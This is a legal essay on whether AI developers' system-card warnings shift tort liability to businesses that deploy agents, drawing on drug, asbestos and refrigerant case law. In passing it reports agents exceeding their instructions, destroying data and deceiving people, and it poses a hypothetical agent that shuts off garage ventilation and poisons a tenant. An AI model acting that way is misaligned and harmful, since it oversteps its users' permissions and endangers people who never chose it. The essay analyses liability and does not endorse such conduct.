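# Whether Warning of an AI Agent's Risky Behaviour Shifts Responsibility for Its Harms to Those Who Deploy It

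## What system cards disclose and what a warning does in law

An AI agent is a computer program, built around a large language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as browsing websites, editing files, running code, sending messages and spending money. The companies that train the underlying models publish documents called system cards that describe what a model can do and how it went wrong in testing. In some cards, the companies now report that a model sometimes does more than its user asked, destroys data or deceives people. If a business deploys the agent anyway and it harms someone, a court may have to decide whether this disclosure changes who pays. American courts have faced much the same question with drugs, asbestos, factory machines and cars, whose makers have long argued that they warned the buyer.

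### Agents and their system cards

A language model on its own produces text when someone asks for it. An agent starts from a goal, draws up a plan and uses tools such as a browser or a spreadsheet to carry it out, with little supervision. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) compares the language model to a copilot and the agent to an autopilot. OpenAI's first agent, Operator, released in January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by typing and clicking in a browser as a person would.

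Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform. The instruction leaves nearly everything open, including which platforms the agent may use, when it should ask for permission and whether it may delegate part of the work. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that no instruction can cover every situation, because foreseeing them all would take far too much work. An agent therefore always has to make some decisions without instructions, and it sometimes makes bad ones.

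The system card grew out of the model card, a short standard description of a trained model that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) defines a system card as a document that brings together a system's capabilities, safety tests, risks, safeguards and limits, along with the developer's reasons for releasing it. OpenAI and Anthropic use the name "system card", while Google DeepMind often publishes similar material as a "model card". The pages on propensities matter most for liability. A propensity is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way under given conditions, and developers usually report it as a rate in tests. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic discusses over-eager behaviour, in which an agent goes beyond what it was asked or allowed to do in order to finish a task.

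The readers Samadi lists for system cards include users, policymakers, safety researchers, journalists and corporate customers who want reassurance, and they need different things from the text. Most warnings in product law, by contrast, have a definite addressee. The developer also chooses the tests and writes the conclusions. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 system card that the examples were selective and many of the evaluations incomplete. A rate measured in someone else's test environment gives a customer only a rough idea of how often an agent will misbehave in their own office.

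### What California and New York require

Two US states have made part of this practice a legal duty. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both apply to "frontier developers", meaning companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and require them to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model.

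California's law, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the report to give a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages and output types, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of "catastrophic risk", their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains all this satisfies the statute. The list in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nearly identical, because legislators rewrote the act in March 2026 to match California's.

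Whether a developer must publish a known risk therefore depends on the definition of "catastrophic". Both states set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An agent that wipes one company's customer records may well have evaded its user's control, but the loss falls far short of $1 billion. Neither act requires a developer to publish how often its model does this, so the system card pages an ordinary business would most want to read are voluntary for now. The ban on materially false or misleading statements is also narrow, covering only statements about catastrophic risk and about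 the developer's compliance with its own safety framework.

Neither act moves liability from one company to another. Each makes its duties cumulative, so complying with it does not remove duties owed under other law. Injured people cannot sue under either act. The state enforces each one, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. The New York act preserves, but does not strengthen, a large developer's ability to argue that some other person or factor was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a serious safety incident. Companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models have no matching duty to publish because they fall outside the New York act's definition, according to a law firm's summary, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier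 AI Developers* (2026).

Developers may not keep publishing the voluntary pages of their system cards. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, Ramakrishnan expects the fear of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, at a time when society relies on them to find those risks.

### From the developer to the person harmed

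Suppose one company trains a model and a second builds it into software for running apartment buildings. A landlord buys the software, gives its agent access to the building's controls and tells it to cut the energy bill. The agent switches off the ventilation in the garage, and exhaust fumes poison a tenant.

The company that trained the model is the developer, and the software company is the integrator. The landlord is the deployer, who set the agent to work and decided what it could access. The tenant is a third party, who neither chose the agent nor saw any warning about it. One company can fill more than one of these roles, as OpenAI did as both developer and integrator of Operator. In longer chains, the warning may not reach the deployer. The integrator's engineers may have read the system card closely while the landlord has never heard of it.

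The tenant's claims would arise under tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm other than breach of contract. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law made by judges, so the details vary by state.

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The landlord would be negligent, for instance, in giving the agent control of safety equipment that the task did not require. Gabison and Xian describe careless selection of an agent for a job and careless supervision of it as two forms of negligence that suit a deployer well. Both come from the law on employers. The developer can be negligent too, for example by releasing a model that disabled safety systems in the developer's own tests.

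Strict product liability does not depend on whether a company was careful. A person whose new heater explodes because of a faulty valve can recover damages from the manufacturer even if it took every sensible precaution. Anyone injured by a defective product can in principle sue any company in the supply chain. Courts recognise three kinds of defect: manufacturing errors, bad design and inadequate warnings or instructions.

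In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff alleges that information was missing or inadequate. The tenant would argue that the developer knew its model tended to switch off equipment without asking and told nobody. Plaintiffs can bring this claim in negligence as well as in strict liability. A design-defect claim is about the product itself, whatever its maker disclosed. The tenant would argue that the developer could have made the model ask for confirmation before touching safety equipment. Many courts require the plaintiff to show such a "reasonable alternative design", a feasible safer version of the product. That may be hard with an AI model. *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm McGuireWoods, raises the question of whether a safer algorithm is sometimes just a less effective one.

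Comparative fault divides responsibility for one harm among several parties by percentage. A jury might value the tenant's injury at $1 million and put 60% of the fault on the landlord, 25% on the integrator and 15% on the developer. In some states the developer would owe $150,000. In others the tenant could collect the full $1 million from any one of the three, and that party would have to recover their shares from the other two.

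Tort law protects people much more readily against physical injury and property damage than against financial loss. This is a problem for office agents, whose typical accident is a deleted database or a mistaken payment. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

### Whether an AI model is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, and for decades US courts treated software as a service. In *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, the defence lawyers McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) recount that courts decided software disputes under contract law, based on the agreement the user had accepted. Courts have begun to move away from treating software as a service, though not all in the same direction.

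The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought in Florida after her teenage son, a user of the Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed, treating the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The judge also found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged a duty of care, and gave weight to the allegation that the defendants knew of the risks when they released the product. A system card records known risks, so it can support a duty of care as well as serve as a warning.

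Commentators disagree about how much *Garcia* decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, says the ruling explicitly rejected the defendants' blanket argument about software. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, says it left the product question open. The judge was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial or appeal in the case will resolve the disagreement.

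OpenAI has told another federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In California, a judge grouped twelve suits against the company, by the National Law Review's count, under the heading *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). McWaters and Stubblefield take this as further evidence that courts are becoming more receptive to product claims. It is weak evidence, because putting similar cases before one judge does not settle whether they are sound.

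Chatbot companies can also raise a First Amendment defence, because a chatbot's output looks much like speech. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* says this may be the ultimate issue in these cases and is still unresolved. The defence probably fits agents less well, because switching off a fan is not an idea or an expression. Under the distinction drawn in *Garcia*, such a case would seem to fall nearer the product side.

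If courts classify AI models as services rather than products, plaintiffs can still sue for negligence. In 2023 a California state court held that social media platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims against them, and in March 2026 a jury found that Instagram and YouTube were negligently designed and operated. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is the better basis for AI cases anyway, because it is flexible enough for systems that do so many different things.

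### What it would mean to shift responsibility

When people say that a warning "shifts responsibility" to the deployer, they may have any of three quite different results in mind.

The warning may discharge the developer's duty to provide adequate information, if it reached the right person. Under the learned intermediary rule, for example, a drug maker meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. An adequate warning defeats a claim for failure to warn, but a design-defect claim, or a claim that the developer was careless to release the model at all, can survive. McGuireWoods also sees plausible grounds for a continuing duty to warn after release when a company keeps updating its software and evidence of harm builds up.

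The deployer's conduct may also break the causal chain. If a court finds that it did, the conduct is called a superseding cause, and the developer is not liable, whatever the claim. Courts usually ask whether the conduct was foreseeable. A landlord who read that the agent ignores limits and still gave it every password in the building acted foolishly, but perhaps foreseeably. The system card can therefore weaken the developer's defence, because a developer that has described what happens when customers grant broad permissions will struggle to argue that it could not foresee a customer granting them.

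The mildest result is that the deployer bears a larger percentage of the fault, while the developer stays in the case but pays less. The warning is then evidence of what the landlord knew, or should have known, when setting up the agent, so it matters a great deal whether the warning reached the landlord.

Contracts can shift losses from the developer to the integrator, but the tenant signed nothing and can still sue the developer. The developer's terms may cap what it owes the integrator, or require the integrator to reimburse it for any judgment. Gabison and Xian expect companies to divide the risk this way once courts and legislators have made clear who is liable in the first place. If the integrator has gone bankrupt by the time the tenant sues, its promise to reimburse is worth very little and the developer bears the loss.

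The case for putting more responsibility on the deployer is that only the deployer knows the setting in which the agent will work. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot tell whether a customer will use it to summarise meetings or to run a ventilation system. Gabison and Xian acknowledge that AI providers resist liability because they cannot measure a risk that depends on other people's plans. The landlord decides which controls the agent can reach and whether a person must approve its actions. Limiting access and requiring approval are often cheap precautions, and a landlord who has read the warning knows to take them.

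But only the developer can change the model. Gabison and Xian apply a familiar principle from law and economics, which places liability on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. They argue that users may be unable to tell whether an agent has a dangerous defect, and that even those who can tell may be unable to fix it. A landlord who takes the system card seriously can restrict the agent, monitor it or decline to use it, but cannot retrain it. If the developer retrains the model, it becomes safer in every building that uses it, including those whose landlords have not read the card.

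## Prescription drugs: warning the doctor instead of the patient

Like AI developers, drug makers know their product better than anyone else but seldom meet the people it may harm. A developer that wants to argue that warning the deployer was enough will therefore look first to the learned intermediary rule, which covers prescription drugs and many medical devices.

### A rule that began with a drug maker's defeat

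Maxine Cornish of Kansas took the drug Aralen every day from November 1958 to December 1962. Its active ingredient, chloroquine, helps many people with arthritis, but in a few it permanently destroys part of the retina. Cornish lost much of her sight and sued the manufacturer, Sterling Drug, for failing to warn her doctors. She won $80,000, and a federal appeals court upheld the award in 1966 in the opinion that introduced the term "learned intermediary".

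*Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish*, an opinion reproduced by Go Syfert, shows how slowly the warning reached doctors. A British medical journal described the eye damage in October 1959. In June 1960 Sterling added it to the drug's "product card", an information sheet that its salesmen later handed to doctors. The company did not write to all doctors about the danger until January 1963, a month after Cornish had stopped taking the drug. Witnesses testified that doctors did not regularly consult product cards and might easily miss a change in one. Sterling lost even though it had put the risk in writing and given it to the right profession, which should worry a developer that relies on its system card.

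Sterling also argued that it owed no warning to a few unusually sensitive people. Some courts had accepted this argument for over-the-counter goods, reasoning that a shopper who does not know about her allergy cannot act on a warning about it. The appeals judges replied that prescription drugs are different because a doctor who knows of the side effect and its symptoms has an excellent chance of preventing the injury, especially if it develops slowly. So the learned intermediary first appeared in the law as a reason to hold a drug maker liable.

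Finally, Sterling argued that Cornish's doctors had carelessly failed to keep up with the medical literature. The judges thought this irrelevant. Sterling owed Cornish nothing if it had made reasonable efforts to warn the doctors, but otherwise it was liable "regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done".

The standard modern statement of the rule is section 6(d) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the American Law Institute's 1997 summary of the case law, which judges may follow or ignore. Justice O'Hern (1999) quotes it in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc*. The maker must give reasonable warnings of foreseeable risks to health-care providers who are "in a position to reduce the risks of harm". It must warn the patient directly when it knows, or has reason to know, that those providers will not be in that position. On this wording, warning a doctor is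 enough only if the doctor can do something about the danger.

Under California's version of the rule, the maker need not warn of risks that are trivial, speculative or already known to the medical profession, as Justice Groban explains in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024). Once the maker has adequately warned the doctor of the other risks, informing the patient is entirely the doctor's responsibility. A patient whose doctor fails to do so can sue the doctor but not the maker.

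Only the duty to warn shifts this way. New Jersey's courts, for example, have refused to give drug makers blanket immunity from claims that a drug was badly made or badly designed.

### Why courts rely on the doctor

The main reason for warning the doctor is that the doctor understands the drug and also knows the person who will take it. In the classic description, from 1974, Judge John Minor Wisdom called the choice of a drug a medical judgement "bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative" (the remedy). The maker knows only the drug, and the patient cannot judge technical information about it. California's judges have worried that a patient who reads such information without help may refuse life-saving treatment.

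O'Hern lists further reasons, taken from the legal scholar Lars Noah. Courts did not want manufacturers to undermine patients' trust in their doctors by contradicting the doctors' advice. Manufacturers also had no good way to reach patients, because pharmacists usually dispensed pills from bulk containers and any leaflet from the factory stayed at the pharmacy.

The doctor's legal position also matters. Patients cannot get a prescription drug without a doctor's consent, so there is always a doctor whom the maker can warn. Doctors owe their patients a duty of care and can expect to be sued if they ignore a warning, which gives them a reason to read it.

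### What makes a warning adequate

All of this depends on the doctor having received an adequate warning. The best-known list of criteria for an adequate warning comes from a Tennessee case. In 1988 a doctor prescribed the diabetes drug Micronase for Bessie Richards. The label on her bottle had instructions to take one tablet before breakfast and to keep medicine away from children. She kept the bottle on top of her refrigerator, next to the aspirin. Her 26-year-old grandson, who thought he had the flu, apparently mistook the tablets for aspirin. His blood sugar fell so low that he suffered permanent brain damage.

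Upjohn, the manufacturer, had explicitly warned the doctor and the pharmacist of this danger in its package inserts and stressed that patients needed proper instructions. In *Pittman v. Upjohn Co*, Justice Reid (1994) upheld judgments for all three defendants. The lower court had found that none of them owed a duty to a man who had not been prescribed the drug.

Jaffe (2017) sets out the court's criteria for an adequate warning as a federal appeals court later restated them:

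- It must indicate the scope of the danger.
- It must communicate how serious the harm from misuse could be.
- Its physical form must be enough to alert a reasonably prudent person.
- A bare instruction may fall short if it leaves out what happens to people who ignore it.
- The means of conveying it must be adequate.

Whether a warning is needed, and whether it is adequate, also depends on the expertise of the people who use the product, according to a line from the opinion in Go Syfert's *Pittman v. Upjohn Co* that a federal court repeated in 2021. A phrase such as "severe hypoglycemia" may be enough for a doctor but useless to a grandson with the flu. Sterling's product card shows how a warning can fail on the last criterion alone. A system card may well have the same problem, since it sits on a website until somebody looks for it.

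A label can also describe the harm clearly but leave out the decision that leads to it. Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic in Vermont in April 2000 with a migraine. A physician assistant gave her the antinausea drug Phenergan by "IV push", an injection straight into the vein. Some of the drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her hand and then her forearm.

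The label had warned that the drug could cause gangrene requiring amputation if it entered an artery. It had also described injecting such drugs through the tubing of a working intravenous drip as "usually preferable", but it had not specifically warned about the push method. Witnesses at the trial explained that a drip almost entirely removes the risk, while even a careful clinician who uses the push method will occasionally expose an artery to the drug.

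There was evidence that the assistant had also made mistakes, giving more than the label's dose and continuing to inject after Levine complained of pain. The jury nevertheless found that no intervening cause had broken the link between the poor label and the injury. It awarded $7.4 million, which the judge reduced to account for Levine's earlier settlement with the clinic and the assistant. The clinic's share of the blame therefore lowered what the manufacturer, Wyeth, had to pay, but Wyeth was still liable.

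### Approval of the label is not a complete defence

Wyeth mainly argued on appeal that a state jury could not find its label inadequate because the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), holding that a manufacturer is responsible for the content of its label at all times, including after approval. FDA regulations let a company strengthen a warning before seeking the agency's approval, and Wyeth could have done so as amputations accumulated. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations, and Wyeth had known of the first since 1967.

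The FDA's approval of a warning still helps the company's defence. The trial judge had told the jury to treat Wyeth's compliance with FDA requirements as evidence, but not proof, that the warning was adequate. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, a company could still win if it had clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning. New Jersey goes further and presumes by statute that an approved warning is adequate unless the plaintiff shows otherwise.

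### If the doctor would have prescribed it anyway

A bad warning does no harm if a good one would have changed nothing. The drug cases suggest that this can happen, because even a good warning may not reach the patient. Doctors may not read what manufacturers send them, or may read it and not pass it on. In a 1997 FDA survey of 1,000 patients, which O'Hern cites, only a third said their doctors had told them about dangerous side effects of the drugs they were taking. Some patients may have forgotten being told, so the true share may have been higher, but it was probably still well below 100%.

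Michelle Himes's case raised this problem. She had severe depression, and at least nine drugs had failed to help her. Her doctor then gave her 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a brief current through the head to cause a seizure. She says she was warned only about short-term memory loss and that the treatment left her with permanent brain damage and amnesia. Somatics, which made the device, pointed to her doctor's testimony that he would have recommended the treatment even if he had known of those risks. A federal trial judge thought this testimony defeated her claim. The appeals court was unsure what California law required and asked the state's highest court.

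Justice Groban answered that the patient's choice matters as well as the doctor's. A patient can win by proving that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that an "objectively prudent person" in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment, even though the doctor still recommended it. The court chose an objective test because anyone who has been badly hurt will sincerely believe that they would have refused. It also admitted that few prudent people would refuse a last-resort treatment that their doctor thought necessary to save their life. *Himes* may therefore help more patients avoid early dismissal than win at trial.

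The reasoning is based on informed consent. Patients make the decision with their doctor's advice, and the purpose of warning the doctor is to help the patient decide well. A few other state supreme courts have suggested that only the prescribing decision counts, though Groban notes that none of them had considered this argument. The defence lawyer Boranian says plaintiffs in later cases have already tried to stretch the ruling.

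A better warning can also change how a doctor treats a patient even if the doctor still prescribes the drug. One of the decisions Groban quotes mentions reducing the dose. Similarly, a business that reads a frightening system card may well use the AI agent anyway but give it less access.

### Where the rule gives way

The exceptions mostly apply where no doctor is really exercising judgement. In 1968 a federal appeals court held that the maker of a polio vaccine had to warn recipients directly, because they received it at mass clinics where no doctor weighed the risks for each person. In 1985 the highest court in Massachusetts required direct warnings for contraceptive pills, because women usually chose the pill themselves and saw the doctor about it once a year, which left the doctor in a fairly passive role.

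In *Perez*, New Jersey added an exception for advertising. Wyeth sold Norplant, a contraceptive made up of six capsules that a doctor implants under the skin of the upper arm. According to the women who sued, the company promoted it on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan*, praising its convenience and leaving out the pain and scarring that removal could cause. They cited a study in which a third of women had difficulty with removal and 40% had pain. O'Hern concluded that a company that makes direct claims to patients should not be wholly excused from warning them. Drug companies had spent $1.3 billion on advertising to consumers in 1998, so they could hardly claim to be unable to reach patients.

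Few courts have followed New Jersey. A federal appeals court applying Texas law had kept the ordinary rule for the same contraceptive. WLF (2013), a group that files briefs supporting manufacturers, told Tennessee's highest court that New Jersey was still the only state with an advertising exception, and that only West Virginia had rejected the rule altogether. WLF had an interest in making the exception look unusual, but its count suggests that *Perez* is a minority view.

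Advertising to doctors can also undermine a warning. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), the California Supreme Court accepted that a vigorous sales campaign could nullify the warnings on an antibiotic's label. The argument would apply easily to AI. A developer whose advertisements urge businesses to leave an agent running overnight will have trouble relying on a paragraph about destructive actions in its system card.

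### How far a deploying business resembles a doctor

Courts have had to decide whether a business that buys a dangerous product is like a doctor who prescribes one. In *Evelyn Nye v. Bayer Cropscience, Inc., et al* (Justice Lee, 2011), Tennessee's highest court refused to extend the rule to a company that had sold asbestos insulation to a factory. Justice Lee drew on a 1986 ruling about the solvent benzene, in which a federal court in Connecticut listed five differences between an industrial buyer and a doctor: purpose, expertise, access to the product, relationship with the person at risk and exposure to lawsuits. All five bear on AI agents, some more than others.

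The analogy with doctors fails for the landlord who used an agent to cut an energy bill. A doctor chooses a drug for the good of the patient, but the landlord was more like a manufacturer who chooses a solvent because it works and treats the health of the staff as one consideration among several. Because the landlord kept the savings while the tenant was exposed to the exhaust fumes, the landlord had a reason to accept more risk than the tenant would have. The analogy isn't needed when the agent endangers only the deployer's own files, because the business that received the warning is also the victim.

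**Licence and expertise.** Nobody needs a licence to deploy an agent. The Connecticut court observed that a company may know all about a chemical's industrial uses and still be a poor source of advice on its medical risks. Similarly, a property manager may understand ventilation but not know what a 2% rate of over-eager behaviour in a developer's tests means for the building. A bank with its own security engineers is much better placed to interpret that figure, so a court could reasonably treat the two differently. The RISE Act, a bill in Congress, is closer to the medical model because it limits its protection to AI that licensed professionals use.

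The chain of companies behind an agent makes this harder. The integrator's engineers may understand the model, but only the landlord knows the building. Neither has the combination of knowledge that Judge Wisdom described, and warning one of them does not give the other the knowledge it lacks.

A doctor judges each patient's case before writing a prescription. A deployer typically sets an agent's permissions once, after which the agent may take thousands of actions that nobody reviews. This is closer to the mass vaccination clinic, where the manufacturer had to warn patients itself. A business that insists on approving every risky action is more like a doctor, at least if the person approving them continues to read each request, but this makes the agent less useful.

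**Control over access and dose.** The law requires a doctor's approval to get prescription drugs. Industrial chemicals and most commercial AI agents have no similar restriction. But a deployer has excellent control over an agent's equivalent of a dose, because it sets the agent's permissions. This is where a deployer most resembles a doctor, and it is the developer's strongest argument.

In *Cornish*, though, the judges valued a warning to the doctor partly because the damage came on slowly enough for someone to notice the symptoms and stop the drug. An agent can delete a database before anyone knows that something is wrong. The deployer therefore needs to be warned which settings are dangerous before it chooses among them. Wyeth's label had failed to give the physician assistant roughly this kind of warning.

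**A regulator's review.** The FDA approves the exact text of a drug's label before the drug goes on sale, but that approval did not protect Wyeth from liability. No American agency approves the text of a system card, even under the California and New York disclosure laws. A developer also cannot argue, as Wyeth did, that a regulator prevented it from giving a stronger warning, because it can rewrite the card whenever it likes.

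**Other ways to warn.** Drug makers could once say that they had no practical way to reach patients. A developer can usually reach the deployer through the product, for instance by making the agent stop and describe the danger before it deletes anything. In *Nye* the court thought that even a seller of asbestos insulation might have printed warnings on the product or held information sessions with the factory. A court that expected this of such a seller is unlikely to find a developer's warning on page 90 of a PDF adequate. This reasoning doesn't extend to the tenant, since the developer has no more contact with tenants than Sterling had with Cornish.

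In the drug cases, the duty to inform the patient passes to the doctor, whom the patient can sue. The Connecticut court doubted that this worked in factories, because workers' compensation laws generally stop employees from suing their employers. An employee hurt by an employer's AI agent would often face the same obstacle. A tenant or customer would not, so the analogy holds fairly well for people outside the business, if the deployer can afford to pay damages.

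Tenants lack the patient's right to refuse. Nobody asks them whether they consent to an agent running the ventilation, so the argument that allowed Himes's case to continue is of little use to them. A tenant who sues the developer over a poor system card would probably have to show that a better one would have changed the landlord's behaviour. If the landlord would have set up the agent the same way, the failure-to-warn claim is likely to fail however bad the card was, and the tenant would have to argue instead that the developer should have built a safer model.

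## Refrigerant and asbestos: buyers and workers who should know the danger

Courts have mostly kept the learned intermediary rule for drugs and medical devices, so companies that sell to other businesses often cannot use it. They have two other defences to a failure-to-warn claim. Under the sophisticated user defence, a maker need not warn trained people about a danger they know or should know about. Under the sophisticated intermediary defence, a supplier may sometimes rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn users. Both look promising for AI developers, because many of their customers are engineers and many of their models reach the public inside other companies' products.

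### A technician who should have known

William Keith Johnson repaired commercial air conditioners in California. He had completed a year-long course and held the Environmental Protection Agency's highest certificate for technicians, which allowed him to buy refrigerant for large systems. His work included brazing, a kind of welding, on pipes that might still contain the refrigerant R-22. When R-22 gets hot enough, it can break down into phosgene, a poisonous gas. Johnson said breathing it on the job had scarred his lungs. He sued American Standard, which had made one of the units he repaired, for not warning him.

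The trade had known about this danger since at least 1931. From 1997, Johnson received a safety data sheet every time he bought R-22. He sometimes read it, but said he had not understood from it that he should avoid heating the refrigerant. He had never heard of phosgene, and when he noticed its smell of fresh-cut grass, he kept working.

The California Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008). It held that a manufacturer is not liable for failing to warn a sophisticated user of a danger if that user "knew or should have known" of it. The main reason is that a warning tells nothing new to someone who already knows the danger, so leaving it out cannot have caused the injury. The judges also feared that people would stop reading warnings if manufacturers had to repeat what everyone in a trade knows.

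But Johnson apparently did not know. The court held that this made no difference, because the test is what trained technicians generally know. A manufacturer cannot find out which of them misread a manual or forgot a lesson, but it can fairly predict what the group knows. The judges added that people who present themselves as trained are claiming to have the usual knowledge, and the manufacturer should not have to pay if they lack it. The court more or less admitted that this is hard on someone who honestly missed the lesson.

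California allows the defence in both negligence and strict liability cases. Federal judges in New Jersey and Michigan have allowed it only in negligence cases, reasoning that strict liability requires a seller to warn every foreseeable user.

The defence grew out of section 388 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which requires a supplier to warn if it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger. According to Mondaq's *The California Supreme Court Adopts the Sophisticated User Doctrine*, the Restatement's test depends on what the manufacturer had reason to believe about its users, while the California court's test depends on what the users themselves should have known. Because the court also cited the Restatement with approval, manufacturers can arguably use either test.

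### A supplier that left the warning to its buyer

Between 1969 and 1979, William Webb handled asbestos cement pipe as a warehouseman and truck driver. The pipe left a dusty residue and had no warning label. In 2011 he learned that he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that comes from inhaling asbestos fibres. Johns-Manville, the oldest and largest maker of asbestos products in the United States, had made the pipe. Webb sued Special Electric, which had arranged for a South African mine to ship crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville. The recipe for the pipe did not call for crocidolite, but traces got in because Johns-Manville recycled broken bits of its other products.

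The jury put 49% of the fault on Johns-Manville, 18% on Special Electric and 33% on others. Special Electric argued that it had no duty to warn such an expert buyer about asbestos, and the trial judge set aside the verdict against it. The appeals judges disagreed, and the California Supreme Court also ruled for Webb in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016).

The court took its rule from comment n to section 388, which deals with suppliers who tell the buyer about a danger but not the people further down the line. Comment n requires reasonable care to get the information to "those whose safety depends on their having it". From this the court derived two conditions, both of which the supplier must prove:

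- The supplier gave the buyer an adequate warning, or knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
- The supplier actually relied on the buyer to warn the people downstream, and it was reasonable to do so.

Whether a supplier can reasonably rely on a buyer to pass on a warning depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to do so, and whether the supplier could have warned people directly. In a 1990 Californian case, a maker of ski bindings met this standard. Its bindings did not release properly with certain boots, but it had told a rental shop how to recognise and treat those boots, and it had no effective way of reaching each skier. According to the American Law Institute, Utah's highest court has adopted the same standard of "reasonableness in the circumstances".

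Special Electric failed on both conditions. Witnesses disagreed about whether the sacks of crocidolite had carried warnings at the time. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but nobody had shown that it knew crocidolite was especially dangerous, and at least one Special Electric salesman had told customers that it was safer than other kinds. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. Even if it had, the jury could have found this unreasonable, because a former employee testified that Johns-Manville had failed to warn even its own workers before the mid-1970s.

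Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed that Special Electric should lose but thought the rule too generous to suppliers. She would have required them to warn the buyer or to know that the buyer was actually aware of the danger. She argued that warning a direct customer is little burden, and that if a supplier may assume its buyer knows, the buyer may assume the same about the next company, "and so on down the chain".

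Suppliers will seldom win before trial, even under the majority's more generous rule. Plaintiff Magazine's *Toxic-tort litigation* called the decision quite favourable to plaintiffs because it makes the defence depend on so many disputed facts. The magazine is written for plaintiffs' lawyers, but the court itself said that the jury usually decides whether reliance was reasonable.

### Dangers from parts that someone else adds

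A product can also be safe when sold but become dangerous when the buyer adds something to it. Several companies supplied the US Navy with pumps, blowers and turbines that needed asbestos insulation or parts to work. They often delivered the equipment as bare metal, and the Navy added the asbestos. Two sailors who served on ships with this equipment developed cancer. Their families could recover little from the asbestos makers, which had gone bankrupt, so they sued the equipment makers for failing to warn of the danger.

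The families won by six votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). The majority held that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires a part that someone else adds, if it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and if it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger. The majority rejected a rule based on foreseeability alone because, Justice Kavanaugh wrote, it would force companies to imagine every possible use of their products and would overwhelm users with warnings.

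The dissenters thought the maker of the dangerous part should be the one to warn about it. Justice Gorsuch asked whether sellers of hot dog buns would now have to warn about processed meat. The ruling binds courts only in maritime cases, where the law has always given sailors special protection. In 2012, California's highest court had taken a view close to Gorsuch's.

If courts applied the majority's rule on land, it would affect integrators most. A coding tool that cannot work without a language model resembles a pump that needs insulation. The tool's maker would have to warn customers about a model's dangerous tendencies if it had reason to know of them, even if each customer picked the model from a menu. Replacing the model with a similar one would not end this duty, because the rule also covers parts that the maker knows will need replacing.

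The developer's position is less clear. A model cannot delete files until someone gives it tools, so a developer that sells it for use in agents arguably has to warn about the dangers of combining the two. But the developer would not have to foresee that a landlord might connect the model to a garage fan.

### Design claims survive

After losing to American Standard, Johnson continued his case against the companies that made the refrigerant. He now argued that R-22's risks outweighed its benefits and that safer refrigerants had been available. In *Johnson v. Honeywell International Inc* (2009), Justice Armstrong let this design-defect claim go ahead. He wrote that the sophisticated user defence "concerns warnings" and saw no logical reason to apply it to a complaint about the refrigerant itself.

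Johnson's other claim, that the companies' safety data sheets left out information required by a Californian statute, failed. Armstrong held that a sophisticated user cannot recover for a missing warning, even one required by statute, because he is already expected to know what it would have said. If a legislature required developers to publish how often their agents exceed instructions, an expert deployer in California might therefore be unable to sue over a missing figure, though the state could still enforce the statute.

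In another Californian case, *Chavez v. Glock*, a three-year-old boy shot his father, an off-duty police officer, with the officer's service pistol and left him paraplegic. The father complained that the pistol had a light trigger pull and no safety catch. Plaintiff Magazine's *Sophisticated users have rights, too* (2012) explains that his police training defeated the claim that Glock should have warned him, but he could still argue that the design's risks were greater than its benefits. Once a plaintiff in California shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that its benefits outweighed its risks.

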